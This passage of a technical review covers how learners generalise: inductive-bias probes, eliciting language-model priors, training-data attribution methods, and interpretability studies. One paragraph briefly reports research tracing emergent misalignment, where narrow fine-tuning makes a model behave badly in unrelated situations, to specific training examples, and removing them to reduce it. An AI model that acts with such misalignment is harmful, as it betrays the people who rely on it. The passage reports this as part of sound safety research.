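*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result partly to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Each bin started with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its bin's list had an *R*² of 0.86, too low for the network to calculate distances reliably.

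Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. They then used linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to read a quantity from a network's internal values. The result depended on how many recent positions the network could use:

| Positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
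|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network given 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and it predicted future positions more accurately than the network given two. The same type of network, trained on the same orbits, can therefore represent them differently depending on the format and amount of input. Similarly, switching from gallons to quarts changed what a linear learner predicted.

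Liu and colleagues didn't use the inductive bias probe, so their reply doesn't show that the network given two positions would pass the original test. The high *R*² for force may also result partly from the network's accurate predictions. Over a short time step, a planet's acceleration is roughly proportional to its next position, minus twice its current position, plus its previous one. A network that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore contains nearly everything a linear formula needs to recover the force, whether or not it uses force in its calculation.

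The ellipses do reveal a limitation of the original test. A planet's orbit and its place on that orbit contain much the same information as its position and velocity. But the synthetic tasks were linear functions of positions, velocities and masses, which could be hard to learn for a network that stores this information as ellipses. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst must specify the hypothesis in advance. A low score is evidence against a bias towards one description of the state, but the network may still have a bias towards another.

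Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose a different use for probes. Earlier studies had trained probes to predict properties of words, such as grammatical tense, from a language model's internal representations, and some found that random representations worked as well as trained ones. Immer and colleagues treat the representation and the probe together as one learner and calculate its evidence, which is the probability it assigns to the correct labels before it has learned from any of them. A learner that can produce four equally likely labellings of a dataset, one of them correct, has evidence of 1/4. A more flexible learner that can produce 256 has evidence of 1/256, and one that can't produce the correct labelling has evidence of zero. They choose the best probe for each representation, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single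 choice of probe. Across 28 tasks, random representations never beat trained ones. However, this method measures how useful a representation would be to another learner, not how the original network would generalise from new data.

### Searching without a hypothesis

Dorrell and colleagues train a second network, the meta-learner, to generate labels, so they don't have to name a rule in advance. The learner trains on about 30 of the labelled points and predicts the rest. The meta-learner then adjusts its labelling to reduce the learner's errors, and the process repeats with a fresh learner. Without a penalty, the meta-learner would give every input the same label, so the researchers add one that makes it spread its labels between −1 and 1. The final labelling is a function that the learner generalises easily.

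The method was checked on learners whose biases are known from kernel theory. For a kernel learner with inputs on a sphere, 99% of the invented function consisted of the smoothest non-constant patterns, as the theory predicts. Adding a penalty that makes each new function uncorrelated with the earlier ones produces a list of functions in rough order of difficulty. For linear and kernel learners, a complete list describes the whole bias, because the error on any function is the sum of the errors on its components. Errors don't add up this way for neural networks in general, so for them the list is only a guide.

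The meta-learner can also look for a labelling that one learner generalises well and another doesn't. Given a kernel learner and a linear one, it found a function on which the kernel learner's error was about ten times lower. Such comparisons could show how a particular design choice affects generalisation, although Dorrell and colleagues found it hard to train the meta-learner reliably when the two learners were similar. The meta-learner also outputs only labelled points, so someone has to recognise the rule behind them.

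Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, work in the opposite direction by fixing the data and adjusting the learner. In over 6,000 small language models, they replaced the fixed curves that units apply to their inputs with adjustable ones. They tuned the curves on one kind of text, froze them, and trained new models on another. Curves tuned on ordinary language generally helped with both language and code, but curves tuned on mathematics made models worse than standard ones at both. Only 128 numbers carried over from one model to the next, so a small change to a learner can affect which data suit it. The experiment doesn't identify which rules the altered models tend to learn.

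Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, summarise the behaviour of many trained networks with a simpler model, a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel defines how similar two inputs are, and similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. Li and colleagues train many networks, collect their predictions, and find the kernel that makes those predictions most probable, rather than deriving the kernel from a network's design. When they did this at successive stages of training on sums of waves, the kernel first contained only slow waves and later included faster ones. This agrees with earlier evidence that networks learn slowly varying patterns first.

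The fitted kernel also shows how quickly predictions change with each input feature. Li and colleagues compared each network's kernel with one fitted to the training data. In five of seven datasets, networks whose kernel was closer to the data's kernel had a smaller gap between training and test error. In the other two, the relationship was reversed, possibly because the type of kernel suited some networks or data poorly. A surrogate can only capture patterns that its kernel can express. The type of kernel used for the waves, for example, couldn't reproduce the sharp corners in some networks' outputs. The study covered only small networks that predict numbers.

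### Drawing out a language model's prior

Companies rarely let outsiders fine-tune their largest models freely, and running the full inductive bias probe on them would be expensive. Vafa and colleagues therefore put the ambiguous data in a prompt for three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the force magnitude at ten of them, without saying what the numbers were. Within one solar system the force depends only on the distance from the sun, so anyone who thought of Newton's law could have worked out the rest. Most of the models' predictions were poor, even though their training text contained plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems.

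Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, use prompts to estimate a model's prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possibility before receiving any evidence. For example, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and continued for 12 rounds. They ran 100 of these chains.

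The method assumes that the model answers by sampling from *p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*)*p*(*h*), where *h* is the lifespan, *d* is the current age and *p*(*h*) is the prior. If a lifespan is drawn at random from the prior, and an age is drawn at random given that lifespan, then a new lifespan sampled given that age also follows the prior. Repeating these steps therefore keeps the lifespans distributed according to the prior, and long chains that start elsewhere approach that distribution.

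GPT-4's estimated priors for lifespans and several other quantities looked similar to people's. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a prior obtained this way predicted separate judgements about how strongly a protein affects a gene. It did hardly better than a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene on, the typical error was 0.19 with the estimated prior and 0.21 with the equal one. For proteins that switch a gene off, it was 0.27 compared with 0.26.

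In another test, GPT-4 read the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Its estimated prior was concentrated near 0% and 100% heads, as if it expected most coins to be completely biased. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model with no such expectation could produce the same result. Suppose the model always repeats the proportion it was given, so that it predicts 30 heads in 100 after seeing three in ten. The next ten flips are then generated with a 30% chance of heads, but they might give two heads or four, so the proportion drifts from round to round. Once a round gives no heads or all heads, every later round does the same. The average proportion over many chains of rounds doesn't change, so of the chains that start at 30%, 30% eventually end at all heads and 70% at no heads.

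These final proportions depend on the starting point, whereas a true prior wouldn't, so Cui and Yu recommend varying the start. They tried this on six models from 2024. On coin flips, GPT-4o mini's results changed with the start, almost exactly as they would for a model that repeats the proportion it is given. Two Claude models gave stable results centred on 50% heads. All six models gave stable results on lifespans. Stable results don't prove that they reflect a prior, though. GPT-4o's coin-flip chains ended at almost 100% heads wherever they started, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so chains could get stuck only at all heads.

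## Can a prediction be explained by the training examples behind it?

For some learners, we can trace every prediction exactly to the training cases. Suppose a learner fits a straight line by least squares to three points, at *x* = 0, 1 and 2. Its prediction for a new *x* is a weighted sum of the three labels, in which the label at *x*<sub>i</sub> has the weight

1/3 + (*x*<sub>i</sub> − 1)(*x* − 1)/2.

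When a line is fitted by least squares to training examples at *x* = 0, 1 and 2, its prediction at *x* = 4 is a weighted sum of their labels, with weights −1.17, 0.33 and 1.83. If the labels are 0, 3 and 3, the prediction is 6.5. The first weight is negative because raising the label at *x* = 0 makes the line less steep, which lowers the prediction at *x* = 4. A nearest-neighbour learner puts all its weight on the example at *x* = 2 and predicts 3.

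Both explanations are lists of three weights that add up to 1, but they come from learners that generalise differently. At *x* = 10, the line's weights are −4.17, 0.33 and 4.83, while the nearest-neighbour learner still puts all its weight on *x* = 2. The two lists for *x* = 4 don't contain enough information to work this out. Each list explains only one prediction, so explaining how a learner generalises requires the rule that produces its weights.

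The weights show how a prediction would change if a label were different, but not how it would change if an example were removed. Removing the point at *x* = 2 makes the line steeper and raises its prediction from 6.5 to 12, even though that point's label had a large positive weight. The nearest-neighbour prediction stays at 3 because the next closest example has the same label. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that, for language models, removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mix of data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't apply to the others.

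### Influence functions

With three examples, we can retrain the learner without each one and see what changes. For a network trained on 50,000 images, this would mean training it another 50,000 times. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a technique from statistics that estimates the effects without retraining. It asks how the loss on a test input (the error measure that training reduces) would respond if one training example *z* counted very slightly more:

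*I*(*z*, *z*<sub>test</sub>) = −∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

The last term, ∇*L*(*z*), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which lists how that loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. It is large for examples the model fits badly. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the model's weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes that would raise the training loss a lot and enlarges changes that would barely raise it. The first gradient then converts the change in the model's weights into a change in the test loss. The average training loss gives each of the *n* examples a weight of 1/*n*, so removing one reduces its weight in that average by 1/*n*, and the estimated effect of removal is −*I*/*n*.

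The same method can estimate changes in the line's prediction at *x* = 4:

| Example removed | Influence estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | −0.58 | −3.5 |
| *x* = 1 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| *x* = 2 | +0.92 | +5.5 |

The estimates are in the right order, but two of them are too small by a factor of six because they extrapolate in a straight line from a tiny change, and removing one example in three is a large one. The problem is usually milder when removing one example in 50,000, but it returns when people remove groups of examples, as Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*.

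Koh and Liang compared influence with similarity, using a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s made the model less confident in recognising a new 7, although pixel overlap would suggest that all of them helped. On a version of the task with all ten digits, the influence estimates closely matched the results of retraining for the 500 most influential images.

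The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and that the loss has a single minimum, like a bowl. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions. The Hessian is also too large to compute directly, since it has 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million weights. Methods for large networks, such as EK-FAC, approximate it.

### Datamodels and tracing the training run

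Another approach is to learn the effects of data from examples of retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's loss on one test input, and fit a formula that predicts this loss from the subset. Such a formula is a datamodel, a term that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, give the usual linear version:

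*f̂*(*D*) = Σ<sub>i∈D</sub> *τ*<sub>i</sub>

Here *D* is the subset, and *τ*<sub>i</sub> is the amount that example *i* adds to the predicted loss. Fitting a datamodel this way makes no assumptions about the shape of the loss, but it requires many training runs. It also treats each example's effect as fixed, whatever other examples are present. No set of fixed contributions can reproduce the nearest-neighbour learner's results, because removing *x* = 1 or *x* = 2 alone doesn't change its prediction, but removing both lowers it from 3 to 0.

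*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates influence by working backwards through the whole training run, starting with the finished model's loss on the test input and using the run's saved states. At each step, it calculates how much each example in that batch affected the final loss, including the effects carried forward by later steps. Adding these up gives the exact influence of each example, without assuming that training reached a minimum. The only remaining approximation is extrapolating from a tiny change in an example's weight to its removal. This works well only if the influence changes smoothly as the example's weight changes, and many standard training procedures need modification before it does.

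MAGIC also holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so it estimates how one particular model would have turned out with different data. Most earlier methods estimate the average over many training runs, which describes the learning algorithm. Averaging MAGIC's results over several starting points would also estimate that average.

Methods that trace a training run with less computation take shortcuts, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error that one of them introduces. These methods usually assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the change to each weight separately. Deng and colleagues removed single examples from single training steps and compared the real effects with the estimates. For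 GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. (The learning rate controls how much each step changes the weights.) For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. In a small digit classifier, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error builds up from step to step, so it is worse with high learning rates and for examples used early in training.

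### Checking the estimates by retraining

The standard test of faithfulness for these methods is the linear datamodelling score, or LDS. Researchers remove a random portion of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model, and record its loss on a test input. They repeat this with other random portions, often hundreds of times, and calculate the rank correlation between the real losses and those the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. A method can get the order right even when it gets the sizes badly wrong, as in the table for the line.

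Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on text from Wikipedia. They used 50 test passages and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | One saved model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One saved model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

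Ilyas and Engstrom had reported similar scores for MAGIC when they removed 1% of the data: 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, and 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that MAGIC predicted the actual size of the losses almost exactly. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) got a score above 0.99 for a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories. On CIFAR-10, they got 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%.

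These results show that exact attribution is possible in practice for small changes to the data, but the language-model scores cover only fine-tuning, not the much larger body of text from which the models first learned. MAGIC also needs a separate calculation for each test input, which takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduced the computing needed by running the calculation on combinations of test inputs, but this lost much of the accuracy. With 100 calculations for 500 inputs, the score at 1% removal was 0.45 for images and 0.55 for stories.

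Scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, uses random halves of the training set, a much larger change than removing 1%. The test also removes examples at random, while people who use attribution usually want to remove particular ones.

### Does the same data matter to small and large models?

Because retraining large models takes a lot of computing power, researchers often estimate the effects of data on small ones. Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether this works by training language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. For each of six tests, they checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss did the same for models with 760 million weights. The correlation was generally high, even for models with 57 million weights, which took 175 times less computing power to train.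 On some tests, the losses of small models that did no better than guessing still predicted which datasets would help the large ones.

However, models with 40 million weights were less reliable guides on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Results for individual questions also matched less well than averages did, especially on SQuAD. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, attributions from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest network's losses nearly as well as its own attributions did, with an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both scores are low, so this is better evidence that small networks are an adequate substitute than that either set of attributions is accurate. The largest language models in the study were tiny by current standards.

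### Uses with language models

Some studies have tested attributions by removing the identified examples and retraining the model. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on text related to biological hazards, and used MAGIC to find the word fragments that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of fragments raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

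Attribution can also target a general behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any behaviour that researchers can express as a smooth function of the model's weights, such as the total loss over a set of test inputs. Quirke and colleagues describe a way to do this when no set of correct answers exists. The model writes several responses, a second model scores each one for the behaviour, and the attribution method looks for training examples that made high-scoring responses more likely. Jaburi and colleagues had earlier used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, to particular training examples. Removing those examples reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

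Methods that estimate influence without retraining the model can rank the training examples very differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. The methods relied on gradients, the models' internal states, separate text-similarity models, or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples, but methods of different types agreed little. A plausible list of influential examples from one method is therefore weak evidence on its own. The study didn't compare the rankings with the results of retraining, so it doesn't show which are right.

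### One answer or a pattern?

Even a correct list of influential training examples leaves the reader to work out what they have in common, which is itself an inductive problem. In the zebra example, if the most influential photographs all show zebras on dry grass, the list doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the zebras or the grass.

Matlin and colleagues discuss a case in which this difficulty had practical consequences. Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output from a small language model to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. The scores had mixed passages that were actually toxic with common words that toxic and harmless text share and unusual words in harmless documents.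 Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and looked for clusters of high-scoring word fragments. Discouraging the model from learning these clusters, which made up about 2% of the text, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

The second result comes closer to explaining a pattern, because it identifies a property of the data that affects the model's output on many prompts. Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should look for such properties, since a ranking of documents applies only to the training run that produced it. However, they caution that the model may not depend on the pattern people recognise in the influential data. An intervention can also work for reasons other than the one that motivated it. The tests on larger models reused the same fragments from the same collection of text, so it is still unknown whether the property would matter in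 other text.

A more mechanical way to describe a pattern would be to calculate each training example's influence on many test inputs. For 500 test images and 50,000 training images, this gives a table of 25 million numbers. The table would be good evidence of how the losses on those 500 images would change if the training data were slightly different, which few other kinds of report address. But it would be too long for anyone to understand, would provide little evidence about a very different training set, and would cover only those 500 test images.

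### Making the attribution exact

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, change the predictor so that they don't have to estimate influence. They train a neural network as usual, then replace its final layer with a simpler learner. One version is a nearest-neighbour learner, which takes a majority vote among the training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the new input. Other versions use the examples that fall in the same decision-tree branch or the same cluster as the new input. In each version, users can look at the exact examples that determined the answer.

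The change had little effect on accuracy. On a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, the nearest-neighbour version was between 0 and 1 percentage point more accurate than the three original networks. On a much larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the differences ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 0.8.

Su and colleagues then looked for sets of training examples whose removal would change a given answer. For the nearest-neighbour version, they found such a set for every test input. The median set contained 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. The sets have to be this large because other examples with the same label replace those removed, as *x* = 1 did for *x* = 2. The version with clusters needed a median of 6,377 examples for toxic statements, from a dataset of 9,900. A complete explanation can therefore be too long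 to read, and showing only some of the examples makes it less faithful.

The explanations are faithful only to the new predictor, and the original network may give a different answer. They also cover only the final step. When Su and colleagues removed examples, they kept the internal representations that the network had learned from the full training set. Retraining the network without those examples could change which inputs it represents as similar, and therefore the answer. The vote shows which examples were closest to the new input, but not which features made the network place them close together.

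## Does looking inside a trained model show how it will treat new inputs?

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read all its weights and record every intermediate value it computes. Researchers try to work out from these numbers what procedure the network carries out. If they get it right, they should be able to predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers rarely test such predictions. They more often alter part of the network and see whether its output changes as expected.

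### The network that learned modular addition

The best-known example of a recovered procedure comes from a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, you subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 55 + 71 = 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). It quickly got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

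Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. It represents each input *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2π*ka*/113, for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the sum of the two inputs' angles, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which equals 1 when *c* is right.
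4. It adds up the five cosines for each *c* and outputs the *c* with the highest total.

A full turn doesn't change an angle's sine or cosine, so 126 and 13 have the same representation and the network doesn't need to subtract 113. With only one cosine, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network needs several values of *k* to separate them clearly. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

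When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved performance. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with this sum lowered the error on new pairs.

This account is short, matches the network's steps and implies the right answer for every pair. The researchers didn't need it to predict the network's answers, because they could run the network on all 12,769 pairs, but it was more informative about training. The angle-adding procedure grew steadily while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The sudden rise came later, when weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically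 derive measures of this growth from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages, so the measures explain the rise only after it has happened. The review also describes an account by Varma and colleagues in which memorising and generalising are competing procedures and weight decay favours the more efficient one. That account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising when researchers train it further on too little data.

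Later work complicated the result. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes Zhong and colleagues' finding that transformers use one of two procedures for modular addition, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract description. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the mathematics of waves suits modular addition in particular, so this case gives little reason to expect such neat procedures for other tasks.

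### Networks that agree on familiar strings and differ on new ones

Li and colleagues set a harder test, in which networks could agree on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones. They trained networks to label strings of brackets as true or false, using data that fit two rules. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, as in correctly written algebra. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, but the new strings satisfied only the counting rule.

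| String | Type | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | familiar | true | true | true |
| `(()` | familiar | false | false | true |
| `)((` | familiar | false | false | false |
| `())(` | new | true | false | true |
| `)()(` | new | true | false | false |

The researchers trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, and varied the strength of weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data, among other things. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Their answers to 1,000 new strings fell into three groups:

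- **Counting.** Sixty-six networks labelled every new string true. Sixty-one of them had only one layer.
- **Nesting.** Twenty-eight networks, all with two or three layers, labelled at least 90% of the new strings false. Only three networks labelled all of them false.
- **First symbol.** About a dozen one-layer networks labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket.

Many networks followed no rule exactly. Only 53% settled into following either the counting rule or the nesting rule on at least 80% of the new strings.

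The first-symbol group shows how little a test on familiar inputs can reveal. These networks labelled familiar strings almost perfectly, although the first-symbol rule gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All the networks in this group had trained without weight decay, which would probably have removed the leftover rule. But weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to count, and two-layer networks more likely to follow the nesting rule. As in Mingard's work on formulas, which rule is simplest depends on the network.

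### Attention patterns as evidence

A transformer's attention heads determine how much each position in a sequence draws on earlier positions. Li and colleagues measured how much the end of the string, where the network gives its label, draws on each bracket. They compared these weights with each bracket's depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A string with equal numbers of each is properly nested if its depth never falls below zero. In `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the third bracket breaks the nesting.

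The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated brackets with negative depth from the others in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds. Most such heads were of two types. A negative-depth detector gives more weight to brackets with negative depth. A sign-matching head does the same if the last bracket has negative depth, but otherwise gives more weight to the other brackets. In `())(`, the detector would give more weight to the third bracket and the sign-matching head to the other three.

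Networks that had a hierarchical head on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new ones. Differences in design don't fully explain this link. When networks were grouped by number of layers and weight decay, in every group where results varied widely, the typical network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of networks with one. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

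To find out whether the networks relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head weight all earlier positions equally. This made the answers to new strings less consistent with the nesting rule in networks with negative-depth detectors, but more consistent in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads therefore interfered with the nesting rule, even though they were about as good an indicator of it as negative-depth detectors were.

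This finding has two limitations. The intervention changed all the heads at once, although changing one at a time had weaker effects in the same direction. The contrast appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is the information a forecaster would have, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

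The classification matters because heads can change roles on new strings. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 23% were not hierarchical on new ones. A quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth detectors. A precise description of one of these heads, based on familiar strings, would have been wrong for new strings. The vaguer description that the network keeps track of depth would still have predicted its answers well.

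The intervention also affected familiar and new strings differently, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). It reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, so a researcher who tested only those might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

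### Does a useful sign have to be a cause?

Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. They argue that a procedure can leave traces that are useful for prediction even if the network doesn't rely on those traces. They compare their work to twin studies, from which geneticists have learned a lot without altering any genes.

A mechanist can reply that something must explain why the trace is correlated with the behaviour. One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that sign-matching heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule. If so, the prediction works because of a mechanism that nobody has identified, and it could fail in networks where that mechanism doesn't produce the by-product. Predicting from correlations also requires many similar networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known. Li and colleagues had 270, but a company with one very large model has no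 such set.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) take the mechanist side in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, arguing that only features the model uses to reach its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. They tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a given prompt was correct. The study of the sign-matching heads tested something different, so those heads may not be an exception to this claim, though they look like one.

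### Predicting errors from causal variables

In one of their tasks, the model has to complete prompts like "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to" with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that models do this by working out whether that name came first or second, then copying the name from that position. The position is a causal variable, an intermediate result that the answer depends on.

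To find where a model stores this information, researchers take a second prompt, in which Carl and Dora are at the shop and the model must say who Carl gives the book to. The right answer is Dora, the second name. They then replace some of the model's internal values on this prompt with those from the prompt about Anna. If the new values carry the information "first", the model should answer "Carl" instead. An automated search finds the values for which this swap works most consistently.

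Huang and colleagues used these locations in two ways. The first method, counterfactual simulation, takes the values that a new prompt produces there and inserts them while the model processes several other prompts that it normally answers correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the variable implies, the method predicts that its answer to the new prompt is correct. If the model computed the variable wrongly for the new prompt, it will tend to give wrong answers after the insertion. The second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value and treats the classifier's confidence as the chance that the model is right.

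They tested both methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model from 2024. Besides the names task, the model had to judge whether a price was within a range, name the country a city is in, answer exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they made two changes to the prompts that lowered the model's accuracy without changing how the task should be solved.

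They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for five of the ten changes. It compares counterfactual simulation with two other methods: the model's confidence in its output, and a classifier that uses the model's internal values at the end of the prompt and is trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

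| Task and change | Output confidence (best version) | Classifier at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries, examples from one unusual country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

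Counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of the ten changes, and value probing was generally worse. On ordinary prompts, the advantage of counterfactual simulation was much less consistent. For the price task, the classifier scored 0.955 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. The classifier had presumably learned to rely on something that correlated with correct answers only in the original prompts.

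Another test made the countries task gradually harder by changing the country used in the prompt's examples. As the model's accuracy fell from 89% with Vietnamese cities to 72% with Surinamese ones, the best AUC for output confidence fell from 0.933 to 0.739. The AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947.

This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help on shifted data, but the method has narrow uses. Researchers need a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For MMLU, they knew little more than that the model picks one of several positions, and the gain over output confidence was small. The method also assumes there is one right way to solve the task, so it doesn't directly address networks that consistently follow a different rule, as the bracket-counting networks did. It needs the new prompt and several runs of the model, so it can flag a probable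 mistake on a given input but can't list in advance which inputs will cause mistakes.

### Can internals reveal what would change a behaviour?

Both studies looked for features that the researchers had specified in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tests tools for reading internals on behaviour that nobody had chosen beforehand. It introduces a procedure called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which works as follows:

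1. A language model, the target, answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
3. Claude proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
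4. Claude then reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers (87%), Gemma wrongly treated the first number as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Deleting the rest of the program made almost no difference, and adding a comment that correctly explained both inputs lowered the error rate only to 73%. The experiments therefore support the explanation that names suggesting a range caused the error.

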